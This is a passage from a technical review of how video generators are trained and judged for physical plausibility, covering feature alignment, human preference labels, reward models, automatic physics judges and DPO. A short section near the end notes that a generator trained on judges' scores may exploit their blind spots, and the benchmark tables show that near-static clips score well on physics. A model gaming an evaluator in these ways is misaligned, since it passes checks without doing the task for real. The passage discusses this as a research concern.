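A single good clip doesn't show that a model has learned the dynamics of a scene either. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because of the scene's dynamics or because the prompt asked for it. The Step-Video developers suspect that some generators succeed on particular prompts by overfitting to specific annotations. Coverage is also much harder in real video than in a simulator, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, because speeds, viewpoints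 and backgrounds vary continuously and in countless combinations.

Others argue that the objective or the architecture has to change. Chefer and colleagues show a 30-billion-parameter generator producing a jogger who repeatedly steps on the same leg. Jogging is common in the training data, so a shortage of examples can't easily explain the error. They conclude that data and scale may not be the only causes. Their remedy, predicting optical flow alongside the picture, made motion more coherent without new data or a larger model.

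Proposals for the architecture differ more. The Step-Video developers argue that diffusion models learn a mapping from text to video without modelling cause and effect. They want to combine diffusion with autoregressive generation, which produces each piece of a video from the pieces before it, but concede that autoregressive models did not yet match diffusion models in quality. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) looks for the flaw in the attention mechanism. *World Models* (2026), a survey, suggests adding explicit physical rules, 3D scenes or simulation engines, and leaves open whether passively recorded video can ever be enough. Kang and colleagues give one reason for doubt. When a ball and a gap differ in width by about a pixel, a viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether the ball fits through.

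### Borrowing features from video encoders

Representation alignment changes the fine-tuning objective without rebuilding the generator. It pushes the generator's internal features towards those of a video encoder, a network trained to analyse video. *VideoREPA* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach because the 2-billion-parameter generator CogVideoX did worse than the 86-million-parameter encoder VideoMAEv2 on a test of predicting whether objects will touch.

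Forcing the two sets of features to match directly damaged the generator, so Zhang and colleagues match relations between features instead. The loss is, in simplified form,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} + \lambda\;\underset{i,j}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\left|\cos(h_i,h_j)-\cos(y_i,y_j)\right|$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the generator's features for two patches of the video, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the encoder's features for the same patches. The cosine measures how similar two features are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The full version averages over pairs within a frame and pairs across frames separately, then adds the two averages. If the encoder's features for a ball in one frame and the same ball in a later frame are similar, the generator's features for them should be just as similar.

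On the benchmark VideoPhy, the share of clips with plausible physics rose after alignment from 32.3% to 40.1% for the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX and from 25.6% to 29.7% for the smaller version. When the smaller version was fine-tuned on the same videos without the new term, the share fell to 23.2%. On VideoPhy2, a related benchmark of human actions, the smaller model's score rose from 67.97% to 72.54%, with no change in prompt adherence. Automatic raters produced all these scores.

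Bhowmik, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2025), in *MoAlign*, object that an encoder's features mix motion with appearance. They first compress VideoMAEv2's features from 768 numbers per position to 64 and train the compressed features to predict optical flow, so that mostly motion remains. They then align the generator with these features, giving more weight to frames that are close together in time. Their VideoPhy2 results include a plain fine-tuning control and their own reimplementation of VideoREPA:

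| Model | Follows the prompt (%) | Plausible physics (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 27.1 | 64.5 | 22.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.4 | 73.1 | 22.8 |
| VideoREPA | 26.1 | 73.3 | 23.0 |
| MoAlign | 28.8 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| First frame repeated | 15.6 | 91.0 | 15.1 |

MoAlign scores 10.5 points higher on physics than its base model, but plain fine-tuning accounts for 8.6 of those points. The fine-tuning data included 16,000 clips made by a much larger Wan model, and these clips may have passed on some of that model's strengths. The share of clips that pass on both criteria rises by only 2.6 points, though most of that gain comes from alignment.

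A frozen picture gets the highest physics score in the table, so a method can also gain points by reducing movement. Bhowmik and colleagues acknowledge that MoAlign sometimes reduces movement. Human raters still preferred MoAlign's videos to the base model's in 68% of comparisons and to VideoREPA's in 78%. Its physics score on another benchmark, VBench-2.0, fell from 53.9 to 48.8, which the team attributes to a lack of training clips about heat and materials.

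Esmati and colleagues also tested the 2-billion-parameter CogVideoX, and their findings complicate the case for borrowing features. The model's internal states separated possible from impossible events better than two larger versions of VideoMAE did. The two teams used different tests, so both results can hold. But if the generator already contains much of the relevant information, the harder problem may be getting that information to shape the output. Neither VideoREPA nor MoAlign shows the effect of using the extra objective from the start of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try this.

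## Why is good human feedback on videos scarce?

Human labels on videos take a long time to collect, and annotators often disagree about them. The labels also lose value as generators improve, because a reward model trained on older generators' faults may not recognise new faults. Most labels only rank one video above another, which gives little guidance when both videos have errors.

### Making 182,000 comparisons

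Building a preference dataset takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues, working with the team behind Kuaishou's Kling generators, collected prompts from the internet in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles, and used GPT-4o to expand them. After removing repetitive, irrelevant and unsafe prompts and polishing the rest with a rewriting model, they had 16,000. Twelve generators, dating from June 2023 to September 2024, turned these into 108,000 videos of three to six seconds. The researchers then matched videos that different generators had made from the same prompt, which gave them 182,000 preference pairs.

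Professional annotators received written guidelines, reference examples and training sessions. They compared videos in pairs, choosing the better one or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (prompt adherence). The winner can differ between criteria. For example, a sharp shot of the untouched desk lamp can win on visual quality but lose on text alignment.

Three annotators judged each pair independently, for a total of 546,000 viewings. When they disagreed, a reviewer chose the final label. The final labels don't show whether the three annotators agreed.

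The motion label also contains little information about physics. Agreement with physical laws is only one of six points that the guidelines list for motion quality. Others include stability between frames and the avoidance of still scenes. A video can lose its motion label because a ball passes through a table, but the labeling doesn't record that reason.

### Comparisons or scores?

The annotators also gave each video a score from 1 to 5 on the same three qualities, so that the team could test which kind of label trains a better reward model. With scores, the reward model $r$ learns to predict the number $z$ that the annotators gave:

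$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x_0, y) - z\right)^2\right]$$

With comparisons, it learns to rate the preferred video $x_0^w$ above the other one, $x_0^l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x_0^w, y) - r(x_0^l, y)\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two videos' rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first video. If the first video's reward is higher by 1, this probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%.

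The model trained on comparisons was more accurate at every training set size. On a separate benchmark of newer videos, it picked the video with better motion in 73.5% of pairs that had a clear winner, compared with 65.6% for the model trained on scores. For visual quality, the figures were 77.1% and 73.6%, and for text alignment, the two models were almost equally accurate.

Liu and colleagues explain that annotators can often see which of two videos is better even when both deserve the same score. Comparisons also remove differences in strictness, since someone who scores two videos 3 and 2 prefers the same one as someone who scores them 4 and 3. However, the benchmark also consists of comparisons, which suits a model trained on them.

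### Hours of watching

An annotator can often judge an image at a glance, but has to watch a video, sometimes repeatedly, to catch an object that vanishes for a moment. In *GeneVA* (2025), a dataset of visual faults in generated videos, annotators had to let each clip play in full before marking faults, and could then move back and forth along the timeline. *GeneVA* also limited them to five faults per video so that they would report the most noticeable ones. This saves effort but leaves some errors unlabelled.

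A few studies report how long video annotation takes. Annotators for *NarrLV* (2025), a benchmark for long generated videos, needed about three to six minutes per video. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous videos, the average was 190 seconds, or 146 when an AI system suggested labels first.

Liu and colleagues describe their procedure but don't say how many hours it took or what it cost, and there appears to be no public figure for a comparable dataset of generated videos. At one minute per viewing, their 546,000 viewings would take roughly 9,100 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. At three minutes, they would take about 15 years.

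Annotation costs are easier to find for real footage than for generated video. *Video Understanding* (2026) cites one dataset of 10,000 videos that cost about $16,000 and took three months to annotate, and another of 5,000 videos that took 100 undergraduates a year. These annotators weren't choosing between generated clips, so the figures give only a rough idea of the money and time that such feedback would require.

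Cost kept early preference datasets small. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*, list three human-labelled datasets with only 500 to 1,000 prompts each. They considered human labels too expensive for a larger dataset, so they had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, make 135,000 preference choices. In one test, GPT-4V matched the human label in about 70% of cases, which is about the same rate at which qualified human annotators agreed with each other in earlier studies.

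### When annotators disagree

*Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement in Video-Bench, a public dataset in which four people rated each video. It counted ratings as consistent if at least three were the same and any other was within one point. Ratings were inconsistent for 28.8% of videos on whether the action matched the prompt and for 42.9% on motion. The test is strict, since two ratings of 2 and two of 3 would fail it, but even that split leaves it unclear what the label should be.

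How often people agree depends on the form of the question. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators passed or failed single videos and also compared videos in pairs. They agreed 77.3% of the time on pass or fail and 54.7% of the time on comparisons. Much of this gap arises because a pass/fail question leaves fewer ways to disagree. The paper's values for kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, imply that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement on pass or fail and 30% on comparisons. After the correction, pass/fail labels are still more consistent (0.49 compared with 0.35), but by a smaller margin.

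Lian and colleagues blame the low agreement on pairs of videos of similar quality, where annotators have to pick a winner almost arbitrarily. They say five-point scores have a related problem because people draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places. They therefore collected pass/fail labels for 250,000 training videos, covering physical plausibility, deformed subjects and prompt adherence. However, pass/fail labels can't rank two videos that both pass.

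Zhai and colleagues also found that comparisons lose their advantage when labels are noisy. As they added inconsistent samples, reward models trained on pairs got worse faster than those trained on scores. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose annotators compared videos directly and had a reviewer settle disputes. The raters in Video-Bench scored one video at a time, so Zhai and colleagues' pairs presumably came from those scores, and each pair would inherit the errors of both. Liu and colleagues' result therefore probably holds for comparisons as reliable as the ones they collected.

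Annotators disagree partly because some differences between videos are hard to perceive. In an evaluation for *TempoControl* (2025), a method for controlling when objects appear, several annotators, all graduate students in computer vision or related areas, found it hard to judge timing when two videos differed by only one or two seconds. They thought it would have helped to know the exact expected moment. This is a serious weakness for physical feedback, because missing or mistimed effects are the most common type of physical error in PhyRubric-Bench.

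People also differ in taste. *TasteRoute* (2026), which chooses generators to suit individual users, keeps each annotator's verdict on whether a video is acceptable, so one person can rank a video that another rejects. A single final label would erase these differences on questions of style, but a reviewer can reasonably settle questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a ball passed through a table.

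Annotators can agree closely when they have concrete criteria and know them well. *Diffusion-APO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 90% agreement among three annotators, and a kappa of 0.82, in its evaluation of visual quality and instruction following.

### Labels age

VideoScore, a reward model from 2024, was trained on human scores for clips of one to three seconds, most of them from generators older than OpenAI's first Sora. Liu and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks. GenAI-Bench has clips of 2 to 2.5 seconds, mostly from generators of the same period. VideoGen-RewardBench, which they labelled themselves, has clips of four to six seconds from 12 newer generators. The table gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which each model picked the video that people preferred.

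| Reward model | Older clips (%) | Newer clips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7 | 50.2 |
| VisionReward | 72.4 | 67.6 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Random choice | 49.8 | 50.3 |

VideoScore did no better than chance on the newer clips. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained on old labels overweights glitches that newer generators have largely overcome, and misses finer detail and longer movements. VisionReward, whose training data included videos from some newer generators, lost much less accuracy.

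The problem also exists in the other direction. Liu and colleagues' model did well on the older clips, but that result used only its text-alignment score. The team left out the visual and motion scores because the older videos differed too much from the training data.

Age doesn't explain the whole drop. Liu and colleagues' annotators labelled the newer benchmark for the same three qualities as their own model's training data, which favours that model over VideoScore, which rates different qualities. VideoScore also did better in Lian and colleagues' tests, with 67.1% accuracy on physical plausibility and deformity in videos from Wan, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0. Those tests used pass/fail labels, and a passing video and a failing one probably differ more than two typical clips do. Old labels may still be good enough for detecting severe faults, even if they aren't good enough for ranking two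 decent videos.

Liu and colleagues' dataset is ageing too. Its newest generator is Kling 1.5, from September 2024, and Kling has since reached version 4.0.

### Different videos, different errors

An annotator also has to know what to look for. Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba separated videos of people from all other videos because the typical errors differ. Videos of people tend to have distorted limbs and hands, while videos of landscapes and objects more often break physical laws or have illogical camera movements. The team collected human labels on 57,000 pairs of videos centred on people and 15,000 other pairs, and told annotators to concentrate on geometric distortion and realism, including natural motion.

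Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) observed in *DenseDPO* that annotators often prefer a clean, nearly motionless clip to one with the requested movement and some visible faults. Training on these choices teaches a generator to produce less motion, a tendency known as static bias.

To counter it, Zhu and colleagues made slow-motion versions of videos by dropping frames and interpolating new ones. They paired each with a normal video whose individual frames looked equally good, so the comparison depended only on motion. This added 7,000 pairs with people and 3,000 without, bringing the totals to 64,000 and 18,000.

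The team then trained a separate ranking model on each set. The model for people was 91.8% and 94.2% accurate on two test sets, while the model for objects and scenes was 78.5% accurate. The training set for objects and scenes is smaller and more varied, and either difference could explain the gap. The results don't show that splitting the data helped, because there was no single model trained on all of it for comparison. But they suggest that feedback is weaker for objects and scenes, where the team expected most violations of physical laws.

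Judging some videos requires training or specialist knowledge. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests whether a video shows the change that an image and a prompt imply. Its 15 annotators already worked with video generation but still had an hour of training. Evaluating The Markup's dance clips required knowledge of each dance.

### When both videos are wrong

Suppose a desk lamp lights in one clip but a hand passes through its base, and in another clip the lamp stays dark. An annotator may reasonably prefer the first. The label then counts in favour of everything in that clip, including the hand passing through the base.

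The formula for learning from comparisons has the same limitation. It depends only on the difference between the two videos' rewards, so it treats a good and a mediocre video the same as a bad and a terrible one if the gap is equal. A reward model can partly learn to tell these pairs apart if other pairs in the dataset include correct videos, but it can't learn what a correct video looks like if none of the generators produced one.

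Pairs in which both clips fail are common for physical events. About 17% of Wan2.2-T2V-A14B's clips on PhyRubric-Bench passed on both adherence and physics. If the model made two independent clips for each prompt, both clips would fail on at least one criterion in at least 69% of pairs (0.83 × 0.83). For Seedance 2.5, which had a pass rate of about 46%, the figure is at least 29%.

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a widely used image preference dataset, where many of the preferred images have local defects or unnatural colours. It also reports that training on preference pairs often improves one aspect, such as smoothness, without making images more realistic overall.

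Two videos being compared can also have flaws at different moments. In over 60% of the pairs that Wu, Kag and colleagues studied, each video was better in some short segments and worse in others. A single label for the whole clip would then reward the winner's bad segments along with its good ones.

### Can a few careful labels be enough?

Several teams have managed with far fewer labels. *LiFT* (Wang, Tan et al., 2024) used about 10,000 annotations, each with a rating of good, normal or bad and a written reason, such as that a waiter in the video isn't nodding. The reason identifies the fault, which is some of the information missing from a bare choice. After training with the resulting reward model, the 2-billion-parameter CogVideoX beat the 5-billion-parameter version on all 16 metrics of VBench, an automatic benchmark.

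But even this small number of labels took a lot of work. Annotators first reviewed every sample and removed obvious mistakes. The team then trained a model on half the data and compared its predictions with the human labels on the other half, and annotators resolved each disagreement. The generator was also trained with real videos, so the labels may not fully explain the results.

The reward model also performed poorly on other generators' videos. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it picked the preferred video in only 58.4% of older pairs and 57.3% of newer ones. Its three-point scale produced many ties, which the testers broke at random, pulling its accuracy towards 50%.

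Wu, Kag and colleagues reduced the need for labels by constructing better pairs of clips. They added different noise to two copies of the same real video and had the generator remove it, which produced two clips with similar motion but different details. Training on labels for short segments of these clips matched ordinary preference training on text alignment, visual quality and consistency with a third of the labelled data, and produced better motion. Annotation time may not fall as much, because a five-second pair split into one-second segments requires five decisions instead of one.

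Zhai and colleagues compared quality with quantity more directly. When training sets were the same size and ties were left out, consistent labels gave higher accuracy than unfiltered ones, with 78.8% against 74.2% on action and 84.9% against 80.3% on motion. The full unfiltered set did slightly better than the small consistent one on both, but the small set did better when ties were included. The percentages fit a test with only 66 untied pairs, so on each measure the gain from consistency is three pairs and the gain from the larger set is one. The test is too small to show whether consistency or quantity matters more.

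A small, carefully labelled set therefore seems most useful for correcting known faults in one generator. A reward model that judges many generators probably needs broader data and regular updates. Automatic labels don't remove the need for human ones. Zhu and colleagues first trained their generator on rankings from their own models, but later used 50,000 human-labelled pairs to correct subtle faults that automatic rankers often miss.

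## How well do automatic judges detect the errors?

Automatic judges are fairly good at detecting when a clip doesn't follow its prompt but poor at detecting physics errors. On PhyRubric-Bench, the best judges' scores correlate with human scores at about 0.6 for prompt adherence and only about 0.3 for physics. Several proposed fixes do better on particular test sets, but each has a weakness that matters if its score is used to train a generator.

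### From pairs to scores

Most reward models learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for ranking items by comparing them in pairs. Liu and colleagues' comparison loss comes from this model. For one pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred video and $r_l$ is the score of the other.

Suppose a reward model scores a clip in which the desk lamp lights at 1.2 and one in which it stays dark at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first clip is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37 if the annotator did prefer the first clip, and −log 0.31 ≈ 1.17 if they preferred the second.

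Training then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the wrong outcome, 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Surprising labels therefore change the model most. This is useful when the label is right, but a careless label on an obvious pair also has a large effect.

The basic model has no place for ties. Liu and colleagues use an extension with one more number, $\theta$, which sets how common ties are. With $d = r_A - r_B$, it can be written as

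$$P(A \text{ better}) = \sigma(d - \log\theta), \qquad P(B \text{ better}) = \sigma(-d - \log\theta)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The team set $\theta$ to 5. Two clips with equal scores then tie with probability 67%, and each wins with probability 17%. At a difference of 0.8, a tie is still the likeliest result (61%), and the higher-scoring clip wins only 31% of the time. At a difference of 3, it wins 80% of the time.

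The model trained with ties has to give two clips widely different scores to indicate a clear preference, and it can give tied clips similar scores. The version trained without ties often gave quite different scores to videos that annotators had rated equal. A generator trained on those scores would learn preferences that no annotator had expressed.

### Keeping the prompt out of the visual score

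Liu and colleagues call the reward model they trained this way VideoReward. It builds on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, and processes two frames per second at roughly 448 by 448 pixels. It scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately.

Many earlier reward models compute all their scores from the last token of the input, after the network has processed both the video and the prompt. The prompt can therefore affect scores that should depend only on the picture, so the same video can get different visual-quality scores with different prompts.

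VideoReward prevents this through the order of its input. Each token in its network can draw only on the tokens before it. VideoReward places one special token for visual quality and one for motion quality between the video and the prompt, so neither can depend on the prompt. A third token, for text alignment, comes after the prompt. A final layer turns the network's features at each of the three tokens into a score. The drawback is that the motion score can't allow for a prompt that asks for a still scene.

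Excluding ties, VideoReward's accuracy on newer clips was 73.6% overall, 75.7% for visual quality, 74.7% for motion quality and 72.2% for text alignment. When a tie counted as a third possible answer, overall accuracy was 61.3%. VideoReward has no physics score, so these figures don't measure how well it detects physical errors.

### Prompt errors and physical errors

Chen and colleagues tested both abilities on the same clips. They ran nine judges on all 2,433 videos in PhyRubric-Bench and compared the results with scores that human reviewers had checked. The table shows six of the judges. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The last column gives the chance that a judge scores a clip that passed on physics higher than one that failed, where guessing would give 50%.

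| Judge | Correlation, prompt adherence | Correlation, physics | Ranks passing clip higher, physics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.46 | 0.02 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.46 | 0.14 | 57 |
| VideoScore2 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 56 |
| VideoPhy-2-AutoEval | 0.21 | 0.23 | 63 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.60 | 0.31 | 68 |
| PhyRubric-Judge | 0.61 | 0.32 | 68 |

The two Qwen models are general vision-language models not trained specifically for this task. The larger one has almost 30 times as many parameters but is no better on prompt adherence and is still weak on physics. VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, which was trained on 62,000 human annotations from two older benchmarks, does about equally badly on prompt adherence and physics.

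Chen and colleagues built PhyRubric-Judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,600 videos from four generators. An AI agent had labelled the videos using a checklist for each prompt, but the finished judge needs no checklist. It takes the prompt and 16 frames, and returns both scores and a short diagnosis, such as that balls appear and vanish on the table from 1.3 seconds on. The training raised its physics correlation from 0.02 to 0.32, level with Gemini 4 Argon, a much more expensive kind of model to run on every clip. However, its training labels and the test labels follow the same scoring rules, which gives it an advantage over judges trained on other scales.

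It also did somewhat worse on physics for the six generators it hadn't seen in training (0.29) than for the other four (0.35). More data would probably help, since the physics correlation was 0.22 with a quarter of the training videos and 0.25 with half. The correlation for prompt adherence barely depended on the amount of data.

Two judges with the same correlation can give very different pass rates. Gemini 4 Argon passed 3% of clips on both criteria, while the human reviewers passed 14%. For Seedance 2.5, Gemini's pass rate was 13% and the reviewers' was 44%. PhyRubric-Judge came closer, at 32%, but ranked Veo 3.1 above Seedance.

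Averages over many clips are much more reliable than single scores. Across the ten generators, PhyRubric-Judge's pass rates correlated at 0.93 with those from human raters, because many of its errors on single clips cancel out. The two commercial generators are far ahead of the rest, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, a judge too weak to trust on one clip may be good enough to compare generators. Using such a judge for training is harder, because training rewards or penalises individual clips.

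### Why physical errors escape

One likely cause is that judges receive only a small part of the video. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has about 120 frames, and PhyRubric-Judge receives 16 of them, or about one every third of a second. In the mustard and ketchup clip, the spoon jumps to a new place in 0.12 seconds. Sampled frames from before and after the jump would show the spoon in two positions, as normal stirring would. An event that never happens is easier to detect. For example, a phone that stays on the balcony rail is there in all 16 frames.

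Small objects are a related problem. The judge's frames are at most 448 pixels across, so a ball 40 pixels wide in a frame 848 pixels wide shrinks to about 21 pixels.

The agent that labelled Chen and colleagues' training videos first views 16 frames from the whole clip, then requests up to 16 consecutive frames around the event, cropped to the relevant area if necessary. On the benchmark, human reviewers left both of its scores unchanged for 88.1% of clips, and the physical errors it missed were typically brief or small. The agent also had a checklist and a more capable model than PhyRubric-Judge, so closer viewing may explain only part of its accuracy.

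More frames alone don't make a judge accurate. In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected human answers to 444 yes/no questions about 30 generated videos and put the same questions to two vision-language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 24 frames per second and answered 61.5% of the physics questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 received 8 frames per second and answered 64.6% correctly.

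Both models answered about 88% of questions about objects correctly. On questions about actions, which were slightly harder than those about physics, Gemini got 59.5% right and GPT-5.5 got 63.4%. These numbers don't support Pothiraj and colleagues' description of accuracy on actions as high. Judges seem good at recognising what is visible in a single frame but weak at following what happens over time. Prompt adherence is easier to judge partly because much of it concerns objects.

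The models also tend to answer yes, and sometimes describe what normally happens instead of what the clip shows. In one clip of burning paper, smoke shoots out sideways like a flare, but the judge described it as rising with a slight sideways drift. A judge with more physics knowledge could make this mistake more often, because its answers may depend more on how smoke normally behaves.

Disagreement between people also limits how high a correlation can be. Pothiraj and colleagues' annotators agreed less about physics than about actions, especially when a clip broke physical laws badly. Such disagreement is less likely to explain the low figures on PhyRubric-Bench, where pairs of reviewers agreed on 95.3% of verdicts. However, both reviewers had started from the agent's answers.

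### Asking more specific questions

Three of the repairs replace one overall rating with many small questions. When the agent used the checklists that Chen and colleagues prepare in advance, its verdicts were close to the reviewers'. But people have to review a checklist for each new prompt, and the agent calls a commercial model several times for every video. That is slow and expensive if a training run has to score many thousands of clips.

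A smaller judge benefits from a checklist only after training. When Chen and colleagues trained PhyRubric-Judge with the checklist as an extra input, its physics correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.37. Giving the checklist to the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its correlation from 0.02 to −0.07.

Pothiraj and colleagues propose Physics Question Scene Graph (PQSG), in which a language model reads the prompt and writes questions about objects, actions and physics. For a scene where two grabber tools drop a ball and a block onto pillows, the questions include whether there are two pillows, whether a tool releases the ball, and whether the pillows compress when something lands on them. The graph links each question to any earlier ones it depends on. If there is no ball, the answer to every question that depends on the ball is automatically no. A vision-language model answers the rest, and the score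 is the share of yes answers.

The team generated 260 videos with four generators, and people rated 195 of them, from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1. When GPT-5.5 answered the questions, PQSG's overall score correlated at 0.48 with people's overall ratings. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a single score gave a correlation of 0.38, and VideoPhy-2-AutoEval reached 0.35. PQSG's physics score also correlated at 0.48 with people's physics ratings.

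The questions themselves are good. For 20 prompts, GPT-5.5's questions covered 99.6% of the content of questions that people wrote, and 92% of its questions matched something a person had asked. When people rather than a model answered PQSG's questions, the overall correlation rose to 0.80. The main weakness is therefore in the model's answers, although this test covered only 30 videos.

For physics alone, human answers raised the correlation only to 0.57, so the questions must also be flawed. PQSG checks only what the prompt implies, so it may miss a chair that vanishes in the background. It can also count an instruction error as a physics error. If the ball is missing, PQSG marks all the physics questions about it as failed, while the human raters judged the physics of whatever the clip did show. PhyRubric avoids this by recording such items as "not shown".

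Meng and colleagues designed PhyMetric's eight yes/no questions per scene so that half of the correct answers are yes, which means a judge that always answers yes scores only 50%. The judge also receives a short description of the physical law involved, the expected order of events and common failures, written without reference to the generated video. It sees frames from around the time the event should happen. That time is taken from a reference clip and scaled to the length of the generated one, so the judge may get the wrong frames if the event happens early or late.

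PhyMetric's accuracy figures measure how often the judge's answer matches the one a correct video should produce, not how often the judge agrees with people. Wan2.2-14B's score of 76.7%, for example, reflects both the generator's errors and the judge's.

This also changes how to interpret the fall to chance accuracy when a general question about plausibility replaces the specific ones. A judge that always gives the same answer to the general question will match about half of the balanced answers, whatever the video shows. Comparing the judges' answers with human answers is a fairer test. On 100 scenes, the specific questions gave rank correlations of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.25 for the three judges, and the general question gave 0.20, 0.03 and 0.20 with the same background description. The specific questions improved agreement with people only slightly, though they show much more clearly what went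 wrong.

### Scoring motion without language

*PHYPROBE* (2026) scores videos without a language model. A video encoder with 2 billion parameters, which stays unchanged during training, turns 48 frames into features. The evaluator takes the average, spread and maximum of each feature over time, and a network with about a million parameters converts them into a score from 0 (no violation) to 1 (severe violation).

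The small network learned from about 371,000 pairs of videos from seven sources. Its loss has three parts. The first is a Bradley-Terry term that trains the network to give a higher score to the video in each pair that violates physics more. The second fits the scores to human severity ratings where they exist, and the third pulls the scores of real videos towards 0 and those of clear failures towards 1. Without the third part, accuracy at telling real videos from generated ones fell from 98.9% to 68.7% on one test set.

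The complete evaluator scored 98.0% and 98.9% on two sets that paired real videos with generated ones. These scores matter less, since generated videos can also differ from real ones in texture or sharpness. On two sets of pairs of generated videos, which are closer to the comparisons needed for training, it scored 66.1% and 75.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on the first, at 70.5%. The correlation with human ratings was about 0.3 on one of the two sets and 0.6 on the other.

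Accuracy on the second test set depends partly on familiar data. It fell from 75.2% to 58.0% when the training set left out that test set's source. The evaluator can also miss very brief errors because they barely change a summary of the whole clip, and it sometimes gives high violation scores to real videos with unusual movement. The average, spread and maximum don't depend on frame order, so any information about order has to come from the encoder. The score doesn't identify the error, and the evaluator can't detect instruction errors because it doesn't receive the prompt.

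### Cleaner labels

Lian and colleagues build their reward model, SoliReward, on pass/fail labels that they collected for single videos. They pair passing videos with failing ones, even if the prompts differ, and train on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. This produces very many pairs from a limited number of labels.

They also pair passing videos with each other and treat these pairs as ties:

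$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3. It discourages the model from giving a few passing videos extremely high scores for some irrelevant feature, which a generator could then learn to copy. The team never treats two failing videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

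SoliReward also computes its score from several layers of the vision-language model in turn, rather than from the last layer alone, so that fine visual detail can contribute along with the broader meaning of the scene.

SoliReward's accuracy on physical plausibility and deformed subjects was 78.5% for videos like those in its training data and 80.1% for videos from other generators. VideoPhy, an earlier physics judge, reached 67.4% and 65.1%. SoliReward was less reliable outside its training data when judging prompt adherence. Its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 60.3% on other generators' videos, about the same as VideoPhy's 60.5%.

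These figures are hard to compare with VideoReward's 73.6%, because telling a passing video from a failing one is probably easier than ranking two typical clips. The physics result also includes deformed bodies and objects, so it doesn't show how well the model detects a missing effect or a ball that passes through a table.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for training

A correlation of 0.32 means that the judge's scores account for about 10% of the variation in human scores (0.32 × 0.32). To see what this means for training, suppose a developer generates ten clips for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores followed a bell curve, a perfect judge would pick a clip about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. The improvement would be about 0.5 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.32, and about 0.9 with a correlation of 0.61. These figures are only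 a rough guide because physics scores cluster at the two ends of the scale.

In the table, Gemini 4 Argon and PhyRubric-Judge rank a physically correct clip above a faulty one 68% of the time, so they would mislabel about a third of such preference pairs.

The error rate may be even higher in training, where all the clips in a comparison usually come from one generator and one prompt. PhyRubric-Bench mixes prompts and generators, so a judge can gain accuracy by recognising the output of a better generator. *PHYPROBE*'s 66.1% comes from pairs that share a prompt, and rises to 77.2% when the human ratings differ by at least three points out of five. Judges are therefore more useful for separating very good clips from very bad ones than for ranking similar clips.

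A weak signal can still improve a generator if the judge's errors are random, since they partly cancel out over thousands of clips. Developers can also keep only the pairs of clips with a large difference in score, as long as the judge is more reliable on those. If they add a physics score to a prompt-adherence score, though, the generator will probably improve more on adherence, where the signal is clearer.

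Many of the judges' mistakes are systematic. They repeatedly miss the same kinds of fault, especially brief ones and those involving small objects, and a generator trained on their scores may learn to exploit these gaps. If a ball vanishes only between two sampled frames, the judge receives the same input as if the ball had stayed in place. Both clips get the same score, so scoring more clips this way would not teach the generator to avoid the error.

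## How is feedback used to change what a generator produces?

Developers use feedback to improve generated videos in four main ways. They can train the generator on preference pairs (DPO), adjust it along the gradient of a reward model's score, reinforce the better videos in a group (GRPO), or leave the generator unchanged and steer its sampling. Liu and colleagues compared DPO with two simpler training methods on one generator, and DPO performed best. But developers of larger generators have chosen different methods, and their reports don't show which works best.

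### DPO: learning from pairs

DPO needs no reward model in the loop. It starts from the exact solution of the shared objective, in which each video's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x_0, y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid y)} + \beta \log Z(y)$$

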